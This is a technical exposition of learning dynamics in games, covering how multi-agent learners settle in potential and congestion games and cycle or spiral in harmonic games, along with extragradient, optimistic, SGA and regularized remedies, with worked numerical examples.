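Training is also unlikely to settle at a mixed equilibrium. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that a mixed equilibrium of a potential game is a saddle of φ̄, apart from degenerate cases. Because φ̄ is linear in each player's own probabilities, the diagonal of its matrix of second derivatives is zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, some are positive and some are negative, so φ̄ rises in some directions and falls in others. At the mixed equilibrium of the data-format game, φ̄ rises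 if both firms move towards A and falls if they move in opposite directions.

### Teams with a shared reward

The clearest case in AI is a team of agents trained on one shared reward, because that reward is the potential. A team whose agents have individual rewards can also have a potential. Suppose each agent's reward is its marginal contribution, which is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent. The agent's actions can't affect that second score, so any change in its actions changes its reward and the team's score by the same amount. Piliouras and colleagues note that researchers in multi-agent learning widely use such rewards to credit each agent for its own part.

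Most such agents act over many steps in an environment that responds to them. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the definition to this setting. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment, and Vᵢ is agent i's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The game is a Markov potential game if some function Φ of all the policies satisfies

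Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

from every starting state, for every agent i, any two policies πᵢ and πᵢ′ and any policies π₋ᵢ of the others.

Having a potential game in each state is not enough. In one of their examples, agent A receives 2 in state 0 and agent B receives 2 in state 1, whatever they do, so neither state contains any conflict on its own. But the environment stays in its current state if the agents' actions match and switches if they differ. In state 0, A therefore wants their actions to match and B wants them to differ, which makes the choice of next state a game of Matching Pennies. This problem can't arise if the agents share a reward, or if each state is a potential game and the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next.

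Leonardos and colleagues prove that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate equilibrium in every Markov potential game. All agents update at once, each changing its policy in the direction that raises its own expected reward. By the definition of these games, each agent's gradient is its part of the gradient of Φ, so the combined updates are one step of gradient ascent on Φ. The number of updates needed to reach policies where no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone grows at most in proportion to 1/ε². If the agents must estimate their gradients from samples, the bound is 1/ε⁶, so making ε ten times smaller may take a million times as many updates. The theorem guarantees only that the agents reach such policies at some point during training, and the final policies may be worse.

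The result also assumes that each agent's policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. A team of neural networks with a shared reward still optimizes a single function, but training may stop at a point where no small change to an agent's parameters would help, even though a large one would.

Later work has relaxed what the agents must know. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, lets Φ track each player's gains only up to an error α. The players see the state and their own costs, and they learn in a single run without resets. Their average distance from equilibrium is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as T^(−2/15), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of steps. The second is fixed and depends on α, on bias in the players' estimates and on how strongly one player's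 action affects the next state. Halving the first term takes about 180 times as many steps. If the players keep their policies fixed while they collect samples, the rate improves to T^(−1/4), and halving takes 16 times as many steps. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers agents that see only part of the state, when each agent's own part of the environment evolves separately.

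### Games that are almost potential games

Few real games are exactly potential games, so it matters whether the guarantee survives a small error. In general, a tiny change in payoffs can turn settling into cycling. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, give this example, where θ is a small positive number:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
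| **B** | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

Players who move one at a time end at B–B. If θ becomes −θ, the row player leaves B–B for a tiny gain, and play cycles through all four cells forever. The column player gains 2 on one of the moves.

In a game close to a potential game, play eventually stays among approximate equilibria. Suppose that at each step one randomly chosen player switches to a better action, if there is one. Let δ be the largest amount by which any player's gain from switching actions differs between the game and a nearby potential game, and let h be the number of action profiles. Candogan and colleagues prove that, after some finite time, play stays among profiles where no player can gain more than δh by switching actions.

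The proof works by adding up the gains around a loop. If play keeps returning to a profile, it has gone around a loop of at most h improving moves. Each gain differs from the corresponding gain in the potential game by at most δ. The potential game's gains sum to zero around the loop, so the real gains sum to at most δh. Because every move is improving, none of the real gains is negative, so no single gain exceeds δh.

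The bound is loose. In the γ family, which mixes a coordination game with Matching Pennies, δ is 2 − 2γ and h is 4, so the bound is 8 − 8γ. The largest possible gain in the game is 2 − γ, so the theorem rules out nothing until γ exceeds 6/7. But players who move one at a time settle exactly once γ exceeds 2/3. The bound also loosens as players are added, because h grows exponentially. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, so δ must be below a thousandth of a point to keep the bound under one.

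The theorem also depends on the players moving one at a time, which systems in training usually don't do. Candogan and colleagues cover simultaneous moves for fictitious play, where players respond to each other's average past actions. If the game is close enough to a potential game, those averages end up near an equilibrium. An average over t rounds can change by only about 1/t in the next round, so the players are again learning in small steps.

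### Settling in the wrong place

Training can converge to a bad result. In the prisoner's dilemma, learning reliably ends in mutual defection. Agents that share a reward avoid that problem, but they can still get stuck at a poor local maximum. If both firms in the data-format game start with less than a one-third chance of choosing A, they settle on B–B and earn half of what they could. Leonardos and colleagues likewise guarantee only that training reaches an equilibrium, not that it reaches the best one.

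Symmetry can also keep learners from reaching the best outcome. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) describes two drivers and two roads, where the cost of a road equals the number of cars on it. The drivers do best on separate roads, at a cost of 1 each. But if they start with identical strategies and update them by the same rule without noise, their strategies stay identical, and the best they can reach is an even mixture with an expected cost of 3/2. Noise in training would normally break this symmetry, because the even mixture is a saddle point.

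In congestion games, there is a limit to how bad an equilibrium can be. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the optimum with a finite number of drivers, and at most 4/3 times when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. The 5/2 bound is pessimistic for learners. Piliouras and colleagues examined the standard examples that reach it and found that their bad equilibria repel nearby learners. Learners that pass close to these equilibria slow down greatly before moving away.

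Deliberate noise can help players leave a poor equilibrium. Under logit response, one player at a time picks an action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ sets the amount of noise. In a potential game, the long-run probability of each profile is proportional to exp(φ/τ). In the data-format game with τ = ½, the firms spend 85% of the time at A–A and 12% at B–B. Less noise increases the share of time spent at A–A but slows the escape from B–B. A firm moving at B–B tries A 12% of the time when τ is ½, but only once in about 22,000 moves when τ is 0.1.

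### Steps that are too large

Suppose both drivers in Chotibut and colleagues' example are on road A. Either would gain by moving to B alone, and that move would raise the potential. If both move at once, they share B and are no better off, so both move back to A.

The same overshooting can happen with multiplicative weights, and for many drivers it fits in one equation. Let x be the share of N drivers on the first road, and let b be its equilibrium share. With linear costs, the first road costs more than the second by cN(x − b), where c is what one more car adds to the cost of the first road plus what it adds to that of the second. With learning rate η, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the first road by exp(−ηcN(x − b)). Writing a for ηcN gives the map that Chotibut and colleagues study:

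x_next = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

Near equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance x − b by 1 − ab(1 − b). If this factor is between 0 and 1, the drivers approach equilibrium steadily. If it is between −1 and 0, they overshoot by less each time. If it is below −1, they overshoot by more each time and move away from equilibrium. This happens when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for an even split and about 10.7 for a three-to-one split.

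| Round | a = 6, b = ½ | a = 12, b = ½ | a = 24, b = ¾ | a = 24, b = ¾, from 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| 1 | 45% | 31% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 52% | 81% | 17% | 16% |
| 3 | 49% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 51% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 7% | 58% | 64% |
| 10 | 50% | 93% | 43% | 71% |

When the split is even and *a* is above 8, almost every starting point leads to a cycle that repeats every two rounds. At *a* = 12, the share of drivers on each road alternates between 7% and 93%, and their average cost is 74% higher than at equilibrium. As *a* grows, almost all drivers crowd onto one road in one round and the other road in the next, and the average cost approaches twice the optimum.

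With an uneven split, play becomes chaotic once a is large enough. The last two columns show a two-driver game from Palaiopanos and colleagues, in which both drivers start with the same strategy and x is each one's probability of taking the first road. They proved that x can follow a cycle that repeats every three rounds. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, there are therefore cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle. This does not establish that a typical starting point is one of them. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021), Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues extended the result to a much larger class of FTRL rules and found that a stable equilibrium and chaos can coexist in the same game.

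With two drivers, this takes an unrealistically high learning rate, η = 40 in that example. With many drivers, a much lower rate is enough, because a is proportional to the number of drivers. If each car adds half a minute to its road and η is 0.01, an even split becomes unstable above 800 cars. Chotibut and colleagues prove that every fixed learning rate, however small, has such a limit. Lowering the rate over time eventually restores convergence, though possibly after a very long period of disorder, unless the population grows fast enough to compensate. A learning rate that works in tests with a few agents may therefore fail when many copies respond to the same signal.

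Average traffic would not reveal the problem. In all these cases the share of drivers on each road, averaged over time, converges exactly to the equilibrium share, while the drivers' costs and regret stay high. (Those long-run averages can be computed even under chaos, as Bielawski and colleagues show.)

Piliouras and colleagues point out that a learning rate safe for the worst possible congestion makes the agents very slow to respond to the delays they actually meet. If the rates are tuned to those delays instead, the agents can again swing together between the roads. When they do, and delay grows with the p-th power of traffic, the average delay is 2^p times the optimum, or 16 times for a fourth power.

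Leonardos and colleagues saw a similar tension in an experiment with eight agents and four locations. The agents preferred company, but all received a penalty if more than four gathered in one place. The theorem guarantees convergence with a step size of about 0.00000001. The researchers used 0.0001, and all the runs converged to the expected equilibrium. At 0.001, the agents no longer converged consistently.

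Changing the update rule can remove the trade-off. Palaiopanos and colleagues compare the exponential rule with a linear one, which multiplies each action's probability by 1 − ε × cost and rescales. They prove that the linear rule lowers the expected cost potential in every round of every congestion game, even when all players update at once, for any constant learning rate ε small enough to keep the multipliers positive. In their game with two drivers and two equal roads, if both drivers start with a 60% chance of taking the same road and ε is just below 1, the linear rule takes them to 50% in one round. With the same ε, the exponential rule takes them to 36%, and they end up alternating between about 14% and 86%.

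## Why do learners with conflicting incentives circle?

In a harmonic game, under a suitable measure of distance, continuous-time learning moves the players at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so they circle it without getting closer. Real training uses finite steps and noisy payoffs, which both push the players outwards.

### A loop that closes exactly

Let x be the probability that the row player in Matching Pennies shows heads, and y the probability that the column player does. Heads earns the row player 2y − 1 on average, and tails earns 1 − 2y. The replicator equation then becomes

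dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x)

The row player drifts towards whatever the column player favours, and the column player drifts away from whatever the row player favours. This explains why they go around 50–50, but they could still be spiralling in or out. To rule that out, take the product of all four probabilities:

G = x(1 − x) · y(1 − y)

The logarithm of G is easier to differentiate. Its first part, log x(1 − x), changes at the rate

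(1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) · dx/dt = (1 − 2x)(4y − 2) = −2(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y)

The other part, log y(1 − y), changes at the rate (1 − 2y)(2 − 4x), which is +2(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y). The two rates cancel, so G never changes.

G is highest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/16, and falls to zero at the edges, where at least one player uses a pure strategy. G stays constant as the players learn, so players who start anywhere in between reach neither the equilibrium nor the edges. Suppose the row player starts at 90% heads and the column player at 50%, which makes G 0.0225. Whenever one player is at 50%, the other is at 90% or 10%, and when both are equally likely to show heads, they are at 82% or 18%. These points lie on a rounded square that the players trace repeatedly. A small loop near the equilibrium takes about 2π, or 6.3, units of time, and larger loops take longer.

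Legacci and colleagues proved in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* that something similar happens in every uniform harmonic game, with any number of players. Candogan and colleagues had left this open when they defined these games. The proof starts from a theorem about flows.

### Why ordinary distance gives the wrong answer

Another version of Helmholtz's theorem, for ordinary space, splits a flow that fades fast enough at large distances into the gradient of some function and an incompressible flow. A gradient flow climbs its function and generally settles. An incompressible flow, like water, neither bunches up nor thins out, so it can't drain into a point. Applying this split directly to the replicator equation may not correctly show which games settle.

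Legacci and colleagues show that this fails even for a game with one player. Suppose action A pays 0 and action B pays 1. There is nobody to conflict with, and the player's expected payoff, x_B, is a potential. The replicator equation gives

dx_A/dt = −x_A x_B

dx_B/dt = x_B(1 − x_B)

If this flow were a gradient, the derivative of the first expression with respect to x_B would equal the derivative of the second with respect to x_A. But the first is −x_A and the second is 0, so the ordinary theorem cannot be used to identify this game as a potential game, even though it is one. Tracking x_B alone would remove the mismatch, since any flow along a line is a gradient, but the mismatch would occur again with three actions.

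The remedy is to measure distance differently. Under the Shahshahani metric, a small change in a player's probabilities has the length

length² = Σₐ (dxₐ)² / xₐ

so the same change counts for more when the probability is small. Going from 1% to 2% is about four times as far as going from 50% to 51%. One can picture this by plotting 2√xₐ for each action. The mixed strategies over three actions then cover an eighth of the surface of a sphere with radius 2, and the Shahshahani distance is the ordinary distance along that surface.

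The gradient of a function f points in the direction that raises f fastest for a short step of given length. Changing the measure of length therefore changes the gradient, which becomes

(grad f)ₐ = xₐ (∂f/∂xₐ − Σ_b x_b ∂f/∂x_b)

If f is the player's own expected payoff, its derivative with respect to xₐ is the payoff of action a, and the sum is the player's average payoff. The formula is then the replicator equation. So each player who uses exponential weights moves in the direction that increases its own payoff most steeply, under this measure of steepness. In the one-player game, setting f = x_B gives −x_A x_B for A and x_B(1 − x_B) for B, as expected. In any potential game, the players' combined motion is the gradient of the potential.

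### Incompressible games

Legacci and colleagues call a game incompressible if its replicator flow has zero divergence under the Shahshahani metric, meaning that it neither expands nor contracts volumes. This definition refers only to the learning rule. They then calculate the divergence:

div = ½ Σᵢ Σₐ [uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)]

The expression compares the payoff of every action with the player's current average. Apart from the factor of ½, it is the expected value, under the players' mixed strategies, of the sum of gains that defines a uniform harmonic game. If that sum is zero at every action profile, its expected value is always zero. Conversely, if the expected value is always zero, it stays zero as the players put nearly all their probability on any one profile, so the sum at that profile must be zero. A game is therefore incompressible exactly when it is uniform harmonic.

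This agreement is surprising because harmonic games are defined by a network of payoff differences, without reference to learning. It also depends on the learning rule. Legacci and colleagues give the example of players who follow their raw payoff differences, with distances measured in the ordinary way. As long as no player reaches the edge of the strategy space, that flow is incompressible in every game, even one of pure common interest, so we can't infer anything about the players' incentives from incompressibility under this rule.

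The Shahshahani metric makes potential games into gradient flows, which ordinary distance does not. It also identifies the uniform harmonic games as the incompressible ones, though ordinary volume would do this too, since the replicator equation then gives the same sum without the ½. Because the replicator equation is linear in the payoffs, the flow in any finite game is the gradient of a potential plus an incompressible flow.

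### From constant volume to recurrence

Under the replicator equation, a cloud of starting points near a strict equilibrium of a potential game shrinks towards a point. In a uniform harmonic game, the cloud's volume stays the same, although it may stretch into long threads. Such a game therefore can't have an attracting fixed point or cycle, since either would squeeze a cloud to zero volume.

Because volume stays constant, Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that almost every path is recurrent (the exceptions have zero volume in total). A simpler argument shows that at least some paths return. Suppose we follow a small region of strategies to times 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its images all have the same volume, but the space of strategies has a finite volume (under the Shahshahani metric, π for a player with two actions and 2π for one with three), so some of the images must overlap. If the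 images at times 3 and 7 overlap, running both back by 3 units shows that the original region overlaps its image at time 4. Some paths that started in the region are therefore back in it at time 4.

The theorem does not limit how long a return takes. If the region fills a thousandth of the space, the counting argument guarantees that some path returns within a thousand time units. But two players with ten actions each have 18 free probabilities between them, so a copy of their strategy space shrunk to a tenth in every direction has only 10⁻¹⁸ of the volume. For a region that small, the argument guarantees a return only within 10¹⁸ time units. Recurrence still rules out settling in large games, but we should not expect to see a loop close during training.

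Each path must also stay on a fixed surface, because the product of all players' action probabilities is constant in every uniform harmonic game, just as in Matching Pennies. The logarithm of this product changes at the rate

Σᵢ Σₐ (dxᵢₐ/dt) / xᵢₐ = Σᵢ Σₐ [uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)]

which is twice the divergence and therefore zero. Legacci and colleagues find this surprising, since a flow that preserves volume need not keep any quantity constant. The surfaces are nested around the even mixture like the layers of an onion.

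This makes play periodic in small games, where two or three numbers are enough to describe everyone's strategies: two players with two actions each, three players with two actions each, or a player with two actions against one with three. Legacci and colleagues simulated a randomly generated harmonic game of each kind, and the paths formed closed loops around the equilibria. For two players with three actions each, the strategies take four numbers to describe. The paths then lie on a three-dimensional surface, where chaos is possible.

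### Other learning rules and unequal weights

These results cover only exponential weights and uniform harmonic games. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci and colleagues, December 2024) removed both restrictions by proving that every continuous-time FTRL rule is Poincaré recurrent in every harmonic game, including those that need unequal weights.

The Shahshahani metric was no help here because it belongs to exponential weights. They instead rewrote the definition of a harmonic game around one equilibrium, q. Let mᵢ be the total of player i's weights. Player i's part of q, written qᵢ, is those weights divided by mᵢ. A game is harmonic with these weights if and only if

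Σᵢ mᵢ [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(qᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] = 0 for all strategies x

Each bracket is what player i earns now, minus what it would earn if it alone switched to qᵢ. The weighted differences sum to zero across all players. Geometrically, the players' payoffs always push at right angles to the line from their current strategies to q. A stone whirled on a string stays the same distance from the hand because it, too, moves at right angles to the string.

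The form of the distance that stays constant depends on the regularizer. With exponential weights, it is a constant minus the logarithm of a product, in which each action's probability now has its weight as an exponent. In the siege game, let a be the probability that the army attacks and d the probability that the fortress defends. The weights were 1 for attacking, 5 for holding back, 2 for defending and 3 for not defending, so the constant product is

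a(1 − a)⁵ · d²(1 − d)³

The replicator equation gives da/dt = a(1 − a)(2 − 5d) and dd/dt = d(1 − d)(6a − 1). The logarithm of the army's part changes at the rate (1 − 6a)(2 − 5d) and that of the fortress's part at the opposite rate, so the product of the two parts stays constant. If the army starts with a 50% chance of attacking and the fortress with a 40% chance of defending, the probability of an attack swings between 50% and 1.7%, and the probability of a defence between 11% and 76%. Over a full loop, the army attacks 1/6 of the time on average and the fortress defends 2/5 of the time, as in equilibrium.

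The recurrence proof also requires a constant volume. Continuous-time FTRL preserves volume in the space of the players' scores (the cumulative payoffs of their actions) in any game, even a potential game, because the payoff to each of a player's actions depends only on what the others do. Constant volume alone does not imply recurrence, because in a potential game one action's score can keep growing relative to the others, so that the path never returns. In a harmonic game, the constant distance keeps the differences between a player's scores bounded, so Poincaré's argument applies.

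Changing the regularizer therefore changes the shape of the orbits but doesn't stop the circling. Slowing one player down doesn't stop it either in continuous time, because halving a player's learning rate has the same effect as halving its payoffs, and doubling that player's weights keeps the game harmonic. The theorem also covers every game in the γ family with γ below 2/3, so play is still exactly recurrent at γ = 0.65, where potentialness is 0.48.

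All these players keep their regret bounded while repeatedly returning to where they started. Legacci and colleagues call it debatable whether such players have learned anything.

### Finite steps spiral outwards

Computers update strategies in separate steps. In the game with losses xy and −xy, a simultaneous gradient step of size η takes x to x − ηy and y to y + ηx. The new squared distance from equilibrium is

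(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the terms in xy cancel. Every step multiplies the squared distance by the same factor. At η = 0.1 that factor is 1.01, so 100 steps multiply the distance itself by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

| Step size η | Growth in distance per loop | Steps until the distance doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | about 140 |
| 0.01 | 3.2% | about 13,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | about 1.4 million |

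Smaller steps slow the spiral but can't reverse it. If the step sizes shrink during training so that their squares have a finite sum, the learners' distance from the equilibrium stays bounded, but it still increases with every step.

Players who choose probabilities can't spiral outward forever, because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1. Legacci and colleagues show this for Matching Pennies when both players use FTRL with a quadratic penalty. The squared distance from 50–50 grows by a factor of 1 + 16η² per round until one player reaches a probability of 0 or 1. The equilibrium therefore repels the players, whereas in continuous time it only fails to attract them. With η = 0.05 and the players starting at 51% and 50%, reaching the limit takes about 200 rounds. The players end up cycling through best replies forever.

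The same thing happens in other harmonic games because the distance from q is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the players' scores. In continuous time, the scores follow a contour of the bowl, so the distance stays constant. A finite step moves in a straight line along the tangent to that contour, and no point on the tangent lies inside the contour. So with a fixed learning rate, a step of plain FTRL can never bring the players closer to q by this measure.

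This argument does not show how fast the learners move away from equilibrium. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that such learners diverge in two-player zero-sum games, but they did not give a rate. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, gave one for harmonic games that are polymatrix, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games against the others. In these games, the players' distance from equilibrium grows by at least a fixed percentage per step while they stay within any given distance of it. The restriction makes sense because nearly pure strategies hardly change from one round to the next, which slows the growth.

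Lazarsfeld and colleagues also ran the learning rules on a three-player harmonic game. Plain FTRL moved away from equilibrium at a geometric rate, while optimistic learning, which extrapolates from recent feedback, converged.

### Noise has the same effect

Learners usually estimate their payoffs or gradients from a limited sample of play, which adds random errors. In the game with losses xy and −xy, suppose each gradient carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each step multiplies the expected squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η² and adds 2η². If the learners start exactly at the equilibrium, their typical (root-mean-square) distance from it after 100 steps at η = 0.1 is about 1.8.

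Noise would push the players outwards even if the steps were infinitely small. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) study continuous-time FTRL with zero-mean random shocks continually added to the players' scores. They prove that in every harmonic game the expected distance from q grows without bound, however weak the noise.

Shocks that favour neither action still increase the distance on average, again because of convexity. In Matching Pennies with exponential weights, the row player's contribution to the distance is −log(x(1 − x)), apart from a constant, where x is the probability of heads. At 50% heads this is 1.39. A one-unit shock to the difference between the scores of heads and tails moves the player to 73% or 27%, and the contribution rises to 1.63 either way. From 73%, another such shock moves the player to 88%,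 where the contribution is 2.25, or back to 50%, where it is 1.39. These average 1.82, which is more than 1.63.

This outward push fades as the players approach pure strategies. For exponential weights, Cauvin and colleagues' upper bound on the average time to reach a given distance grows exponentially with that distance. They also prove that the players leave any region away from the edges in finite time on average, but the average time to return is infinite. A particular path may still come back, much as the running score in a fair coin-tossing game always returns to zero eventually, even though the average wait is infinite.

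The drift to the edge therefore holds on average and does not mean that the players settle there. Cauvin and colleagues prove that in a harmonic game, no set of actions smaller than the full set is stable when the regularizer is bounded, as it is for exponential weights. A player may nearly abandon an action for a long time, but noise and the other players' responses can always bring it back.

With noise, each player in any game, harmonic or not, comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy infinitely often, and play can converge only to a pure equilibrium. Harmonic games almost never have a pure equilibrium, so noisy play in them almost never converges. Players instead switch irregularly between nearly pure strategies, whereas the theory without noise predicts smooth orbits.

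These conclusions depend on how the noise enters. In an older model from biology, random shocks hit the growth rates of whole populations instead of the scores of individual learners. With the right noise profile, almost any pure strategy can become stable in that model, even one that is not an equilibrium. So researchers need to know the source and amount of a training run's randomness to predict what it will do.

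### When the ideal orbit is a good approximation

Exact recurrence is an idealisation, because it requires infinitely small steps, exact payoffs and a game that is exactly harmonic for some choice of weights. Finite steps and noise in the scores both push the learners off their recurrent paths in the same direction, so there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

The idealisation can still describe a short run well. In the game with losses xy and −xy, 10,000 noiseless steps at η = 0.001 take the learners around the equilibrium about one and a half times, and their distance from it grows by only 0.5%. A plot of the path would look like a closed orbit. At η = 0.1, the same number of steps would multiply the distance by about 4 × 10²¹.

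## Can a different training rule stop the cycling?

A different training rule can stop the cycling in many games of pure conflict. Learners that look one step ahead, or that are penalized for straying from a reference strategy, converge in games where plain learners circle or spiral outwards. The proofs require accurate feedback and small update steps, and most of them assume that every player uses the same rule.

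### Looking one step ahead

In the game with losses xy and −xy, a plain gradient step of size η multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². An extragradient step begins with a trial move:

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx

The players then go back to where they started and take the real step with the gradients from the trial point:

x_new = x − ηy′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx

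When we square these and add them, the terms in xy cancel, which leaves

x_new² + y_new² = [(1 − η²)² + η²](x² + y²) = (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²)

The factor is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, 100 extragradient steps shrink the distance by 39%, while 100 plain steps increase it by 64%.

A plain step moves outwards because it follows the tangent to the circle at its starting point. If the players could instead use the gradients at the point where the step ends, the step would be tangent to the circle through its end point. Every other point on a tangent lies outside the circle, so the step would start further out than it ended. This "implicit" step divides the squared distance by 1 + η². The players can't take it directly, because the end point depends on what all of them are about to do, but the extragradient step approximates it closely. At η = 0.1, the factors by which the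 two steps multiply the squared distance differ by about one part in a million.

Extragradient learning computes two gradients per step. Optimistic learning needs only one, because it reuses the previous gradient to guess the next:

w_next = w − 2ηξ + ηξ_prev

Here w lists all the players' parameters, ξ is their current gradients, and ξ_prev is their gradients one step earlier. The rule uses the gradients the players would have next if the gradients changed again by as much as they just did. At η = 0.1 it also shrinks the distance by about 39% in 100 steps. It is less stable with large steps, and in this game it diverges once η exceeds about 0.58.

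### Convergence in every harmonic game

Legacci and colleagues proved in 2024 that looking ahead stops the cycling in all harmonic games, with any number of players. In their version of FTRL, each player adds η times a guess of its payoffs to its scores and uses the result to compute a trial strategy. It then adds η times the payoffs from the trial to its original scores. The guess can be the current payoffs, as in extragradient learning, or those from the last trial, as in optimistic learning, and each player can use its own mixture of the two.

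If the learning rates are small enough, the players' strategies converge to the set of Nash equilibria. Each player's total regret also stays below a fixed limit, however long play lasts. In Matching Pennies with exponential weights, the theorem holds for learning rates up to 1/8, and at that rate the limit is 16 log 2, or about 11 points.

The theorem does not say how fast the players converge. Lazarsfeld and colleagues later supplied a rate:

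D(t) ≤ 2κ · D(0) · exp(−γη²t)

D measures the distance between the current strategies and the equilibrium they converge to. The definition of a harmonic game gives each player a total weight, and κ is the largest of these totals divided by the smallest. The constant γ is positive and depends on the game and the starting point. The same bound holds for optimistic and extragradient learning. It applies to the last iterate, so the strategies don't have to be averaged over time.

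The theorem assumes that near any equilibrium the players can reach, the incentive to change strategy grows at least in proportion to the distance from that equilibrium. Polymatrix games, which include all two-player games, always satisfy this condition. The theorem also assumes that the regularizer keeps all probabilities above zero, as it does in exponential weights.

The step size is a more serious restriction, because the theorem allows at most 1/880, and less in most games. At η = 1/880, even if γ were 1, the bound would take about 774,000 steps to fall by a factor of e. The number 880 comes from the method of proof, so larger steps may well converge too.

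Harmonic games can have infinitely many equilibria. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also find that the players reach the one that, within a certain set of equilibria, is closest to their starting point, using a distance that weights each player by its total weight.

### Correcting the gradient

Symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA) is an older remedy, designed for neural networks. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and Letcher and colleagues extended the analysis a year later. It uses A, the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian, to correct the players' gradients:

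ξ_λ = ξ + λAᵀξ

In the game with losses xy and −xy, Aᵀξ is (x, y), which points directly away from the equilibrium. Training moves against the gradient, so the extra term moves the players straight towards the equilibrium while ξ moves them around it. If λ equals η, the result is exactly the extragradient step, but λ can be much larger. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, each step cuts the squared distance to the equilibrium by 18%, compared with 1% for extragradient.

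SGA uses only A so that it becomes ordinary gradient descent in a potential game, where A is zero. Consensus optimization, a 2017 method, uses the whole Jacobian instead. Letcher and colleagues give an example in which two players have the same loss and consensus optimization leads them to the point where that loss is highest.

SGA is guaranteed to converge only if the players start close enough to a stable fixed point and both λ and the step size are small enough. It can also converge to a point where each player's loss is as high as possible, given the other's choice. With the losses −(ε/2)x² − xy and −(ε/2)y² + xy, where ε is small and positive, this happens at x = y = 0 whenever λ is larger than ε and the steps are small. Letcher and colleagues therefore add a test that makes λ negative near such points.

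Researchers tested SGA on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random noise into fake data, and a discriminator tries to tell the fakes from real data. The real data were points from 16 clusters on a four-by-four grid, and each network had six layers of 384 neurons. Under ordinary simultaneous training, the generator produced points from only some of the clusters and later jumped between them, much as players in Matching Pennies move from heads to tails. With SGA, it learned the correct distribution within 8,000 iterations, and consensus optimization did about as well.

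In another test, the data had 75 dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction. An ordinary GAN captured essentially only one direction. With SGA, the variances ranged from 0.6 to 1.5. Both tests are tiny by the standards of image generation, and the researchers chose the learning rates for the cluster test by looking at the results. They thought SGA was unlikely to be the best approach, partly because second derivatives are hard to estimate in reinforcement learning.

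### A penalty that acts like friction

A different approach changes the payoffs and leaves the learning rule alone. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, charge each player for using an action more often than a reference strategy does:

new payoff of action a = old payoff − β log(xₐ / μₐ)

Here xₐ is the player's probability of choosing a, μₐ is the reference probability, which must be positive, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each player also receives the opponent's penalty as a bonus, which keeps the game zero-sum without affecting what a player gains by switching.

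In Matching Pennies, let s be the logarithm of the row player's odds of showing heads, and m the same quantity for the reference strategy. With exponential weights,

ds/dt = (4y − 2) − β(s − m)

The first term is the usual one and drives the circling. The second pulls the player back towards the reference, like friction slowing a pendulum. If the reference is 50–50 and β is 0.2, players near the equilibrium close about 70% of the remaining distance on each loop. Perolat and colleagues prove convergence in all two-player zero-sum games and in some games with more players, including zero-sum polymatrix games.

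However, the penalty moves the equilibrium. If the reference strategy shows heads too often, the players settle at a biased point. Repeating the process removes the bias. The players train until they settle, use the resulting strategies as the new reference, and train again. Each new reference is closer to the true equilibrium than the last, unless the players are already there.

The table shows three rounds in Matching Pennies with β = 0.2, from a very poor starting reference.

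| | Row player shows heads | Column player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting reference** | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| **After round 1** | 90% | 26% |
| **After round 2** | 47% | 39% |
| **After round 3** | 48% | 50% |

After the first round of training, an opponent who always showed tails would still win 0.79 points per game from the row player. A larger β makes each round settle faster but keeps the result closer to the old reference, so training takes more rounds.

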